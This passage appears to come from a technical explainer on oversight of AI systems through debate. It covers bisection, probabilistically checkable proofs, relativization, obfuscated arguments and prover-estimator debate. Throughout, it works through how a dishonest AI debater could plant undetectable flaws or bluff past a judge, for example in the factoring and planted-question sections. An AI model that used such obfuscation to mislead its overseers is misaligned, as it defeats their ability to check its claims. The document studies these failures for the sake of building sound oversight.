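4. Bob may stop the debate if he thinks $p$ is wrong. The judge then puts that one question to the oracle many times and compares the share of "yes" answers with $p$.

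If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry decides it. In the paper's example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She excludes one study as flawed and gives a 3/4 probability that a human rater would see the flaw. If Bob objects, raters look at that study alone, and Alice wins if about three quarters of them agree with her.

Bob cannot stop Alice for errors too small for the judge to detect, and these could add up to a wrong answer over $T$ steps. The theorem therefore requires that if every oracle probability shifts by at most $\delta$, the probability of a "yes" at the end shifts by less than $K\delta$. The number of queries the judge makes then grows with $K^2$, not with the length of the computation, so the protocol saves effort only when $K$ is well below $\sqrt{T}$. The honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate and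 taking the majority result can bring that probability as close to 1 as desired.

The result describes how the judge's work grows, and the constants are far from practical. With $K = 1$, the protocol's formula gives about 20 million oracle queries by the judge on the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalized a version of this theorem in Lean, mainly to learn the language. The constants differ between the two versions, and they advise readers who are unsure to trust the formal ones. Lean checks the protocol's mathematics, but it can't establish that AI debaters will predict human raters as accurately as the theorem assumes.

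### Halving the run until one step is left

For a step to be named, Alice must write out every step somewhere the judge can look it up. If two parties run the same program and get different results, they can instead search for the point where their runs diverge. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum studied this under the name refereed delegation, in which a client hires several servers to run a program and assumes only that at least one is honest.

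Suppose the program starts with 1 and repeats one step eight times, doubling the number and taking the remainder after division by 11. The correct sequence is 1, 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3. Alice claims the result is 6, and Bob, who is honest, says it is 3.

| Stretch in dispute | Alice's midpoint | Bob's midpoint | Half that Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 to 8 | 10 | 5 | First |
| Steps 1 to 4 | 4 | 4 | Second |
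| Steps 3 to 4 | 8 | 8 | Second |

Only step 4 is left. Alice has committed to the claim that it starts at 8 and ends at 10. The judge doubles 8, gets 16, takes the remainder 5, and rules against her. Alice chose her first midpoint well, since four doublings from 10 do lead to 6, but that only moved the error into the first half.

Bob can always tell which half to pick. He and Alice agree on the number at the start of the disputed stretch and disagree about the number at its end. If Alice's midpoint matches his, he picks the second half, because they agree at its start and disagree at its end. If it differs, he picks the first half for the same reason. They repeat this until the stretch is one step long. If Alice is honest, every half Bob could pick is correct, and so is the last step.

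Each round halves the stretch. Since $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$, a run of a million steps takes 20 rounds, and a run of two million takes 21. Unlike in the prime-counting debate, Bob's part is feasible, because he only needs to run the program once and either keep its intermediate states or be able to recompute them.

For a real program, the midpoint is the full contents of its memory halfway through the run. In the version Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse, the judge reads one such snapshot per round, so the method suits programs that run for a long time but use little memory. When the memory is large, the parties can instead exchange hashes (short fingerprints computed from the data) and reveal only the part of the memory that the last step uses.

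Two blockchain networks, Arbitrum and Optimism, built dispute games of this kind. They process Ethereum transactions away from the main chain to save fees. An operator posts the result of a batch of transactions, and anyone who has run the same batch can challenge it. The two sides then narrow their disagreement by bisection to a single instruction, which a program on Ethereum executes. The outcome doesn't depend on which side is more trustworthy, but somebody honest has to run the batch and object in time.

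Bisection also requires that two honest runs give the same result. If a step relies on a human rater who answers the same question differently the second time, the search may end at that step even though neither party lied.

### Rewriting the proof so that a flaw spreads

Both methods so far need an honest opponent who has gone through the whole computation. Without one, the judge can only check steps at random. Random checks can work if the argument is encoded differently, so that a single wrong step causes errors almost everywhere.

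For example, a program that starts with 1 and doubles it four times has the transcript 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, at positions 0 to 4. All arithmetic is done with remainders after division by the prime 101, so there are only 101 numbers. Exactly one polynomial $P$ of degree at most 4 takes these values at these positions. The prover, which is the literature's term for a debater with no opponent, writes down the value of $P$ at all 101 positions.

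Every doubling is correct if $P(x+1) - 2P(x)$ is zero for $x = 0, 1, 2, 3$. A polynomial of degree at most 4 with those four zeros must have the form

$$P(x+1) - 2P(x) = c\,x(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$$

for some number $c$, which here is 21. The prover sends $c$. The judge picks a random $x$, reads $P(x)$ and $P(x+1)$ from the table, and tests whether the two sides are equal.

Suppose a dishonest prover uses the transcript 1, 2, 4, 9, 18, in which only the step from 4 to 9 is wrong. At $x = 2$ the left side is $9 - 2 \times 4 = 1$, while the right side is 0 whatever $c$ is. The two sides are different polynomials of degree at most 4, which can agree at no more than four values of $x$. At least 97 of the 101 choices of $x$ expose the error, so one test catches it with a probability of at least 96%. Checking one of the four original steps at random would catch it 25% of the time.

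The advantage grows with the length of the argument. For a million doublings and a table of a hundred million entries, a false transcript passes one test with a probability of at most about 1%. It passes all ten of ten tests, which take twenty reads, at most about once in $10^{20}$ tries. Practical systems choose the positions so that the long product on the right simplifies to a short formula. A dishonest prover might fill the table with numbers that don't come from a low-degree polynomial, so the judge needs further random tests to rule that out. Rules more complicated than doubling require a second table in place of $c$.

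In the 1990s complexity theorists extended this idea to every problem in NP. The PCP theorem ("probabilistically checkable proofs") shows that a prover can encode any solution so that a judge who reads three randomly chosen bits has a fixed chance of catching a false one. Repeating the check raises that chance. In an interactive proof, the prover keeps the table and answers the judge's random questions over several rounds. Shamir proved in 1992 that a single prover with unlimited computing power can use such a proof to convince a polynomial-time judge of any true answer to a problem in PSPACE, while a false answer has only a small probability of being accepted. Debate between two provers also lets a polynomial-time judge decide any problem in PSPACE.

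Sending a judge a table of a hundred million entries is wasteful if the judge will read only twenty of them. Kilian and later Micali found a way to avoid this, which *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes as the origin of the succinct arguments now in wide use. The prover first sends one short hash of the whole table. The judge then picks positions, and the prover reveals those entries with evidence that they match the hash. In Micali's version, the hash function determines the positions, so the prover and judge don't need to interact, and anyone can check the result later. The checking time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of steps. Cryptographers call this an "argument" rather than a "proof" because a prover with enough computing power could find a second table with the same hash.

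A judge that uses such a method doesn't need either debater to know where a flaw is, because the encoding exposes it. The prover must still start from a complete transcript or formal proof.

### The judge must have the rules as code

The equation in the example came from the program's rule, "double the number". One can write that rule as a condition on $P$ and test it at position 57, even though no step of the program corresponds to that position. If the rule were "ask a physician whether the patient is fit to work", one could not write it as an equation, and there would be nothing to ask the physician at position 57.

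In complexity theory, a result relativizes if it still holds when the computation being checked can query any oracle. Naming a step and bisecting both relativize, because the judge can carry out the one disputed step with a single query. The PCP theorem and Shamir's theorem do not relativize because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, they are false for some oracles. This matters for oversight because much of what people want AI systems to do depends on human judgement or outside data. The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team holds that a result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

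Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that no new encoding can do better in general. A simple case shows why. Suppose a program makes a million yes-or-no queries to an oracle and reports whether the number of "yes" answers is even. The oracle's answers are random, so nobody can predict one from the others. Changing any one answer changes the report.

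A dishonest prover picks one of the million questions at random, pretends that the oracle gave the opposite answer to it, and otherwise acts as an honest prover would. Everything the prover sends is then consistent with an oracle that differs from the real one only on that question, so the judge can detect the lie only by asking the real oracle the same question. A judge who asks 1,000 questions will ask that one with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. No encoding helps the judge, because the prover encodes the altered answers as faithfully as an honest prover encodes true ones.

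The general theorem is that, for any reasonable number of steps $t$, there is a $t$-step computation with a random oracle that no judge can check with a number of queries that grows more slowly than $t$. This holds even if the prover and judge exchange many messages, the proof is much longer than the computation, or the judge need only resist provers with limited computing power. A second theorem covers claims that there is a solution the program would accept. For such claims, the proof itself can't be much shorter than the computation.

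In the same example, an honest opponent who has put all one million questions to the oracle can point to the altered answer, and the judge can check it with one query. The impossibility result therefore applies only when the judge faces a prover alone. Even then, it doesn't rule out protocols for easier computations, and Chen and colleagues give some for computations whose output stays correct when a small fraction of the answers are wrong.

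### Folding the opponent into the judge

The theorem seems to threaten debate as well, because any debate can be turned into a protocol with one prover. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) does this by having a single verifier run both the honest opponent's program and the judge's. If the debate is sound and complete, the new protocol is too, because an honest prover can defend a true claim against any opponent and the honest opponent defeats every false claim.

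But the combined verifier makes all the opponent's queries as well as the judge's. In the example with a million questions, it makes more than a million queries, and the theorem of Barbara and her co-authors rules out only verifiers that make far fewer. So folding does not show that the judge in a debate must make many queries. It still extends to debate any limit on single provers that holds no matter how many queries the verifier makes.

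The October 2026 paper proves such a limit for secrecy. Suppose Alice has designed a drug and claims that it passes every laboratory test, but wants to keep its structure secret. The laboratory is the oracle. The mathematical version is a table of random 0s and 1s, with a row for every possible structure and a column for every test, where 0 means a pass. Alice claims to know a row that is all zeros.

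A dishonest prover could pick a row at random and pretend that it contains only zeros. The verifier can tell this prover from an honest one only by asking the laboratory to run a test from that row, which requires knowing the row. A verifier that reliably rejects such liars must therefore also learn the secret row when the prover is honest. This is true even if the verifier may work much longer than the check takes. So in a debate where only Alice knows the structure, Bob and the judge can together recover it. Telling Bob the structure at the start doesn't help, because a dishonest Bob could pass it on.

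Chiesa and colleagues also offer a way to return to a single prover. Suppose the laboratory attaches a digital signature to each result, and the prover keeps a record of every question, answer and signature. Checking that the signatures are valid and that the answers support the conclusion doesn't require calling the oracle, so a succinct argument can prove that these checks pass, and can also keep the record secret. This removes the need for an honest opponent, but the judge must trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results and to guard its key.

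### What succinct arguments assume

If someone breaks the cryptography that a succinct argument relies on, a dishonest prover can produce a valid-looking argument for a false claim, and the judge cannot detect it. Some succinct arguments use only hash functions. Others use elliptic curves, which give very short proofs but depend on different mathematical assumptions.

Elliptic curves look less safe after the events of early December 2026. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of sensitive government systems to replace their older cryptography faster. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that the government's 2 December announcement referred to weaknesses their researchers had found in the mathematics behind some internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda read the NSA's advice as a sign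 that common 256-bit elliptic curves are broken or much weaker than believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, thinks the public wording doesn't settle the question.

*Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that on 6 December the foundation warned that today's computers can attack a cryptographic system used by privacy applications. It urged users of one of them, Tornado Cash, to withdraw their money. Tornado Cash uses succinct arguments over an elliptic curve to let people withdraw a deposit without revealing which one was theirs, so the warning probably concerns the assumptions behind a succinct argument in daily use.

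The evidence on hash functions is more reassuring, though indirect. Anthropic's published attack on lattice cryptography doesn't concern them, and *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that it would take a quantum computer more than $2^{1000}$ operations. In July the company's model Claude Mythos improved an attack on a version of the AES cipher with seven of its ten rounds, but found nothing that threatens the full cipher. According to *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026), that failure is perhaps the more significant result. AES is not a hash function, but it belongs to the same branch of cryptography, which relies on thorough scrambling rather than on problems such as factoring. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't break hash functions either, because their security requires only that no practical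 method can find two inputs with the same hash.

Hash-based arguments rest on an unproven assumption. In *On Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments in Relativized Worlds*, Chen, Chiesa and Spooner note that the known succinct arguments of knowledge that need no secret setup have been proven secure only in a model where the hash function is a random oracle. Real systems use an ordinary hash function and assume that the proof still holds. Naming a bad step or bisecting with full snapshots doesn't require this assumption, but it does require an honest opponent who can check every step.

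## The problem returns where a step cannot be checked

Every method so far starts from an argument that somebody can write out in full, with a rule for each step that a program can apply. Barnes and Christiano think that experts know a great deal that doesn't come in this form. People reach some conclusions by generalizing from many examples rather than by step-by-step reasoning, and debate verifies only the reasoning. A dermatologist may recognize a rash at a glance and be right nine times out of ten, but be unable to say which features separate it from five similar rashes. Being good at diagnosis also doesn't make someone good at finding a mistake in the long textbook argument that a layperson would need.

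Barnes and Christiano wanted debate to bring out whatever an AI system knows, including any consequences of its plans that the overseers would dislike. AI systems learn largely from examples, so much of what they know may resemble the dermatologist's skill.

### What debaters with limited computing power can establish

The 2018 theorem assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power, which let them settle every problem in PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano had used cross-examination to extend this to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that may be exponentially long. They concluded that when debaters must finish in polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA (Merlin-Arthur). A problem is in MA if every "yes" answer has a polynomial-length certificate that a polynomial-time program can check, possibly using random choices, with a small chance of error.

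If Bob has no hint about where a flaw is, he can find it reliably only by going through the whole argument. The argument can therefore be no longer than he can read, so Alice could have written it all down at the start. A reader of the 2020 post proposed that each debater write a complete argument in language the judge understands, and that the opponent quote any passage that lacks support. Barnes replied that this works only for arguments short enough to write down, so it gives MA and not the PSPACE they had hoped for.

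A machine verifier reaches this limit without a debate, by reading the certificate and running random tests where those are quicker. It can't go further, because a problem outside MA has true answers with no certificate short enough to read. A second debater can save the judge most of the reading, as when Bob names one entry in a transcript, but doesn't extend the range of claims the judge can trust.

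MA still allows very long arguments. For example, the 43.1 million lines that classify the finite simple groups are a certificate that computers could write and check in weeks. Barnes and Christiano worried about conclusions whose explicit argument would need more computation than is available for training and running the debaters, and about conclusions with no explicit argument at all.

### When a heuristic replaces a long computation

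In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2024) model the gap between what an AI system knows and what a person can check. They use two oracles, $H$ for human judgement and $D$ for the heuristics that a debater has learned in training. Each responds to a question with "yes", "no" or "I don't know". $D$ can answer every question that $H$ can, and many more. A call to $D$ takes a single step, but it corresponds to a longer computation that uses only $H$ and that a person could check step by step.

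If human judgement and an AI system's heuristics are both computations, a widely held thesis in computer science implies that each can be carried out in simple steps with at most a polynomial slowdown. Brown-Cohen and Irving accept this, but a polynomial slowdown can still make the human-checkable version impractically long. If that version takes $n^{100}$ steps, an input of size 10 requires $10^{100}$ of them.

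Debate seemed to offer a way to avoid writing the long version. Suppose Alice's argument makes 1,000 calls to $D$, and each call can be expanded into 1,000 steps that a human can check, so the full argument has a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice writes only the short version, and Bob names one call that he says is wrong. Alice writes out the 1,000 steps behind that call, Bob names one of them, and the judge checks it with at most one query to $H$. Alice has written 2,000 steps. With five levels instead of two, she would write 5,000 steps of an argument whose full version has $10^{15}$.

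This works only if Bob knows which call to name. Suppose $D$'s honest answer to all 1,000 questions is "I don't know". Alice answers "yes" or "no" to each of them anyway, and exactly one of her answers is wrong. Bob can't tell which, because he has the same heuristics as Alice. To be sure of finding the error, he has to work through the long counterpart of every call, so the debate saves no work. For example, Alice can divide the possible factors of RSA-2048 into 1,000 ranges and claim that $D$ finds no prime factor in any of them. At most two of those claims are false.

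Replacing the human judge with a proof checker makes the check of the last step exact, but it doesn't help Bob choose a path to that step. If the checker instead requires the fully expanded argument, an honest Alice in the five-level debate has to write $10^{15}$ steps or lose.

### Questions with planted answers

Bob does know that Alice is claiming to answer questions she can't answer. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore considered letting him test her. In the factoring debate, Bob picks two large primes, multiplies them and gives the product to a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. He asks the copy which ranges contain a factor. He knows the answer because he chose the primes.

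If the copy can't answer, Bob may make his planted question the subject of the rest of the debate, where he has the advantage. If it can, he must go back to naming a step in Alice's argument. The test works only if Bob can produce questions of the relevant kind along with their answers, and Alice can't tell them from the questions in the real debate. If Bob chose his primes in an unusual way, she could recognize the test, admit ignorance there and keep bluffing in the real debate.

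A cryptographic hash function gives a counterexample. Let $h$ turn $2n$ bits into $n$ bits that look random, and suppose each real question gives a random $x$ of $n$ bits and asks for a $w$ such that $h(x, w)$ equals a fixed target, such as all zeros. To plant a question, Bob needs some $x$ and $w$ that hit the target. The only known way to find such a pair is to try pairs until one works, which takes about $2^n$ attempts, so planting a question is as hard as answering one.

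A slight change to the problem makes planting easy. If each question comes with its own target $y$, Bob can choose $x$ and $w$ at random, calculate $y = h(x, w)$, then give Alice $x$ and $y$ and ask her to find a suitable $w$. No feasible test distinguishes this $y$ from a random one. Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest that the key difference is the freedom to choose the output.

They also tried a more general recipe. Bob picks a problem and a candidate solution, and if the solution fails the problem's test, he reverses the test so that the solution passes. His planted questions then look realistic only if reversed problems are about as common as the originals. This requirement is too strong, because debaters who handle the original problem well would also have to handle the reversed one, which can be intractable. For example, a computer can easily decide whether a network has a route of at most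 a given length between two points. The reversed problem is to decide whether there is a longer route with no repeated stops, which is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

A reader of the post asked why Alice couldn't answer "I don't know" to planted questions. That answer counts against her only if the planted questions are about as hard as the real ones. The respondent conceded that nobody knew how to formalize this similarity or make the protocol work, and promised a different protocol. This was probably the one Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) published in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which accepts only arguments that survive small errors.

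Bob is worse off if Alice has heuristics that he lacks, because she could then build arguments that she can find her way through and he can't. Irving has since written that any such scheme needs Bob to know what Alice knows, for instance because the two are copies of one model and he can read her reasoning. A machine verifier doesn't make up for a weaker Bob, because it can settle only the steps that somebody submits to it.

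### Must a result hold for every oracle?

In June 2025 the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute turned the difficulty of checking human judgement into a test for theoretical results: an interactive proof is relevant to AI safety only if it relativizes. Their main example is Shamir's theorem about single provers. Its proof rewrites logic as arithmetic, with 1 for "true" and 0 for "false":

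$$x \text{ and } y \;\to\; xy, \qquad x \text{ or } y \;\to\; 1-(1-x)(1-y).$$

For example, if $x$ is true and $y$ is false, the second formula gives $1 - 0 \times 1 = 1$, as it should. The judge then tests these formulas at random numbers other than 0 and 1, and no question we could ask a person corresponds to those numbers.

Shamir's theorem fails for a random oracle, but two competing debaters can still settle every problem in PSPACE because they make only actual queries to the oracle. For NEXP, the classical theory uses two provers who cannot communicate. To cover NEXP with an oracle, the debaters again compete, and each can cross-examine copies of the other.

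The team calls its test a heuristic and accepts that someone may find an exception. It also doesn't consider passing the test sufficient. A single oracle that everyone can query represents the limits of human intuition, but representing the limits of machine intuition requires the second oracle, $D$.

One could resist the test because many claims, such as mathematical theorems, involve no human judgement. The team itself exempts settings with stronger verifiers, such as the self-proving models of Amit and colleagues, which learn to give an answer with an interactive proof that it is correct. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) notes that the work on self-proving models concerns computations that already have such proofs.

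The test also treats every source of outside answers as if it had no structure, but structure can help. Chen and colleagues show that if an oracle's answers are the values of a low-degree polynomial, the judge needs just one query, under some standard cryptographic assumptions. A false answer then causes errors almost everywhere, like a wrong step in an encoded transcript. Any database of yes-or-no entries has such a polynomial running through it, and anyone who holds the whole database can calculate the polynomial's values between the entries. Nobody can calculate such values for a dermatologist's answers. Chen and colleagues hope to extend the result to oracles that a simple machine-learning model can learn to predict, but have not yet done so.

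Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) prove in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that if a protocol can only query human judgement and never look inside it, the number of queries needed to find a flawed subclaim grows exponentially with the number of levels in the decomposition. The growth is faster when the argument is more sensitive to errors. They conclude that further progress requires relaxing this black-box assumption, which all earlier theory of debate had shared.

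Requiring results to relativize is too strict as a general rule, but sensible for steps that depend on human judgement. No one has yet described human judgement in a form that a protocol could exploit, so a protocol that needs such a description can't be used on those steps.

### Judgement and observation

Brown-Cohen and Irving illustrate the need for human judgement with Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted laws for New York State that gave him enormous power, and the legislators who passed them did not know how much. A program can confirm that every cross-reference in a draft law points to a real clause, but it cannot determine whether an ordinary-looking definition gives one official too much power. That depends on what legislators would accept if they understood the definition, and the only way to find out is to ask people.

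A model trained to predict those people's verdicts could act as the judge, but it would have the same weakness as the imitation of a human reader that Barnes and Christiano imagined. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such opaque verifiers among their open problems, because debaters can't use a structure they can't see.

Steps that rest on observation are different because they are true or false regardless of anyone's opinion. Suppose a drug requires 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and a hospital database lists a patient's weight as 80 kilograms. A machine verifier confirms that the dose is 400 milligrams. If the patient actually weighs 60 kilograms, the right dose is 300 milligrams, but the proof contains no faulty step. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026) note in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* that one incorrect oracle answer can change the outcome while every ordinary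 step stays valid.

Somebody can weigh this patient again to check the reading, but nobody can repeat weighings from ten years ago. If an argument depends on 1,000 of those old weights and one is wrong, neither debater may be able to find out which. Bob might know from the patients' later health that the conclusion is false and still be unable to identify the wrong weight. The argument is then obfuscated, even though a proof checker would accept every line of it.

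### A thousand subclaims at 99.9%

Even a single probability is hard to check. Suppose the honest debater gives each of 100 claims a 98% chance of being true, the dishonest one gives each 99.99%, and 98 of them turn out to be true. On each of those 98, the dishonest debater's number was closer. Barnes and Christiano therefore score debaters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Relative to the honest debater, the dishonest one then gains about 0.02 points on each of the 98 true claims, loses about 5.3 on each of the two false ones, and ends up well behind. This corrects the incentive on average over many claims, but a judge can't use it to tell who is right about a single claim.

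Combining probabilities is even harder. Suppose a conclusion is true only if all of 1,000 patient records are right, and a debater has established that each record has a 99.9% probability of being right. The probability of the conclusion depends on how errors arise.

| How errors arise | Chance that a given record is right | Chance that all 1,000 are right |
|---|---|---|
| A typist makes a mistake in one record in 1,000, independently each time | 99.9% | 36.8% |
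| A software fault, with a probability of 0.1%, corrupts every record at once | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Somebody has altered exactly one record, chosen at random | 99.9% | 0% |

The first result is $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.368$. In general, if $n$ subclaims have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, then

$$1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i) \;\le\; P(\text{all are true}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i.$$

Here the lower bound is 0 and the upper bound is 99.9%. A machine verifier can confirm both bounds exactly, but they give almost no information about the conclusion. To guarantee a 99% chance that all the records are right, however the errors are related, a debater would have to show that each record has a 99.999% chance of being right.

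A dishonest debater has good reason to aim for the case in the last row of the table. Ten rounds of the logical recipe produce 1,024 assertions, and an honest opponent who considers any one of them alone must agree it is about 99.9% likely to be true.

Barnes and Christiano's rules deal with part of this by using conditional probabilities. If the honest debater knows that either $A$ or $B$ is false but not which, the right answers are 50% for $A$ and 0% for $B$ given that $A$ is true. If one of 1000 records has been altered and the debater doesn't know which, the first record is correct with probability 999/1000. Given that it is correct, the second is correct with probability 998/999, and so on, down to 1/2 for the second-to-last record and 0 for the last. Multiplying these numbers gives 0, which is the correct probability that all the records are correct.

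But somebody has to supply the numbers. The last question is whether this record is right if the other 999 are. Bob says no, because he believes somebody altered a record. Alice denies any tampering and says this record is almost certainly right. This is their original disagreement, and the verifier has no rule for settling it. A judge could assume that errors are independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise, as in heuristic arguments, but 36.8% would then be an estimate rather than a proven probability.

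### Designing systems so that the important claims are provable

Defenders of full checking can reply that overseers can design the system so that safety depends on claims that a proof can settle, and leave the AI's other claims unproven. For example, engineers can build an infusion pump whose controller never orders more than 500 milligrams a day, whatever the AI system recommends. They can prove that the controller's code enforces this limit, even though no proof will show that a recommended dose is the best one for a patient.

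The pump's safety still depends on a physician's judgement that 500 milligrams is harmless and on measurements showing that the motor delivers what the code specifies. The judge can examine both of these assumptions. An obfuscated argument needs many more places where the flaw could be, so moving the uncheckable steps into a short list of assumptions removes much of the problem, even though they remain uncheckable.

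Goldwasser and Kalai propose a similar method for systems that consult outside sources. As in Chiesa and colleagues' method, each source signs its answers, but the AI system also updates its short proof after every step of a conversation or task. The method's security depends on the assumption that a lattice problem is hard to solve. The hospital's signature on the weight of 80 kilograms shows that the hospital supplied the number, but the patient may still weigh 60.

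This reply is convincing where a simple limit captures what people fear, as with the maximum dose. It is much weaker where the whole task is judgement. No simple limit on the text of a law would have revealed what Moses was doing, and Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify a task when the judge can't describe the computation that would perform it. Barnes and Christiano expect many important decisions to be of this kind. Even for the pump, the proof covers only overdoses, so it would also hold for a pump that never delivered the drug.

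## Admitting only arguments that survive small errors

When a task depends on hundreds of human judgements, a few of them will probably be wrong. Barnes and Christiano noted in 2020 that random checks can still settle a long argument if it is robust, meaning that only many flaws would make it wrong. An obfuscated argument fails if even one step in a million is wrong. A judge could therefore let only robust arguments win, so that a debater gains nothing from an argument that needs every step to be right.

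Researchers who pool the results of many studies already run a similar check, leaving out each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes. Li and colleagues think one should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgement at every step and would fail if a single judgement changed. The drawback of excluding such arguments is that some true claims may have no robust argument.

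### Estimating instead of searching

In an ordinary recursive debate, Bob has to name the false subclaim, which he can't do if the argument is obfuscated. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a protocol, developed with Georgios Piliouras, in which Alice, the prover, argues for an answer and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true.

Alice opens with her answer, and Bob states a probability for it. Her opening reward is proportional to that probability. Each round then has four steps.

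1. Alice splits the current claim into $q$ subclaims. An agreed rule determines the claim from the subclaims, for example "true if most of them are true".
2. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. It may depend on the answers to earlier ones, so he can express a belief such as "exactly one of these is false".
3. The judge draws answers to the subclaims from Bob's probabilities, applies the rule, and compares the result with the probability Bob gave the current claim earlier. Alice has said whether that earlier number was too low, too high or about right.
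4. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and it becomes the current claim.

If Bob gave the claim probability $p$, Alice's score for the comparison is $s(z - p)$, where $z$ is 1 if the result is "true" and 0 if it is "false". The sign $s$ is $+1$ if she said "too low", $-1$ if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob's score is always the negative of Alice's, and the stakes rise from round to round. After $d$ rounds, the judge asks the oracle about the current claim and scores Bob's last probability against the oracle's answer in the same way.

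A machine verifier can run almost all of this, because the draws, the rule and the scoring are simple calculations. It needs the oracle only for the last question.

### Why a hidden flaw earns almost nothing

In the earlier example, Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime because none of 1,000 ranges up to its square root contains a prime factor. Each range is a separate subclaim, and exactly one subclaim is false, but neither debater knows which.

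Bob knows that the number is composite, so he gives "prime" a probability of 0%. He gives each subclaim 99.9% and adds that exactly one is false. These numbers fit together, and Alice gains nothing from the comparison between them. She then has to pick a range and a direction. If she says that 99.9% is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining one. Her average gain is

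$$0.999 \times 0.001 - 0.001 \times 0.999 = 0.$$

Saying "too high" reverses the signs, so the average is still zero. If she splits the range into 1,000 smaller ones, Bob gives each a one-in-a-million chance of containing the factor, and she is no better off. Her opening reward is also zero, because Bob gave her answer no chance. If she had said "composite", she would have received the full opening reward.

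Brown-Cohen and Irving compare this to reviewing a program whose author has put all the logic into one giant function. The function probably has many bugs, but the reviewer can't say where they are, and the author probably doesn't know either. Under the new rules, the reviewer only has to express that uncertainty correctly. Alice can gain an advantage only if she knows something about the flaw's location that is not included in Bob's numbers.

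### What Bob has to compute

The right estimates are easy to see in the factoring example, but usually they are not. Bob's numbers don't have to match the true probabilities, provided that Alice cannot tell the difference. Let $g(x)$ be the true answers to the subclaims in a debate about question $x$, and let $h(x)$ be Bob's distribution over possible answers. His estimates are indistinguishable from the truth, to within $\delta$, if every test $f$ that Alice could carry out satisfies

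$$\left|\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim g(x)}\, f(x, z, h(x)) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim h(x)}\, f(x, z, h(x))\;\right| < \delta,$$

averaged over the questions. Alice's score in a round is itself such a test. If Bob's estimates pass all of them, she can gain at most $2\delta$ per round on average, however she chooses her subclaims.

The proof that such estimates exist builds them by repeated correction. It starts by treating all $2^q$ patterns of answers as equally likely. If some test distinguishes the estimates from the truth by at least $\delta$, the next correction shifts the estimates to reduce that gap. This procedure is called online gradient descent, and a standard theorem limits the average gap over $T$ corrections to $C/\sqrt{T}$, where $C$ depends on the number of patterns. Since a correction is made only when the gap is at least $\delta$, there can be at most $C^2/\delta^2$ corrections before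 no test distinguishes the estimates from the truth by that much.

Nobody could carry out this construction, because every correction requires the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute. The proof shows that a Bob of limited size exists, and training would have to find him.

### The two guarantees

Write $V$ for Alice's total score. The soundness theorem holds for every strategy Alice might use. For each one there is a Bob against whom her average score satisfies

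$$\mathbb{E}[V] < \frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is right}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ can be as small as one likes and $\rho$ is the stability parameter. An argument has stability $\rho$ if errors of at most $e$ in the probabilities of the subclaims change the probability of the conclusion by at most $\rho e$.

Bob's size is at most of order $q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2/\eta^2$, where $n$ is the length of the question. Each part of Bob may consult a copy of Alice. The factor $2^{3q}$ arises because Bob represents a probability for every pattern of answers. It is 512 with $q = 3$ subclaims per step, about a billion with 10, and about $2.5 \times 10^{89}$ with 99. A better construction might need less, but the theorem as it stands is useful only when each step has a handful of subclaims.

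The completeness theorem protects an honest Alice. If she can answer every subclaim she introduces, and every step has stability $\rho$, she earns on average at least

$$\mathbb{E}[V] \ge \frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

against any Bob, even one with unlimited computing power. If these conditions fail on a small share of questions, the guarantee covers the rest.

For example, in a debate with one round and $\rho = 2$, the stakes are 1/4 for the opening answer, 1/2 for the comparison in the round and 1 for the oracle's answer. Alice correctly answers "yes". An honest Bob gives her answer 100%, and she earns 0.25. If Bob instead gives it 60%, her opening reward falls to 0.15, and she says that 60% is too low. Bob then has two main options.

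- He gives correct probabilities for the subclaims. They imply 100% for the claim, which is 0.4 above his earlier number, and Alice gains $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$.
- He gives probabilities that imply 60%. Since $\rho = 2$, at least one of them must be wrong by 0.2 or more. Alice picks that subclaim and gains at least 0.2 when the oracle answers.

She ends with at least 0.35 in both cases, so Bob only lost points by lying. The general proof adds up more rounds in the same way. An error that passes down one level can shrink by a factor of at most $\rho$, and the stakes grow by the same factor.

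### Why only the honest side needs stability

The soundness proof does not assume that Alice's argument is stable. Even if she makes an arbitrarily fragile false argument, there is a Bob whose estimates keep her score low.

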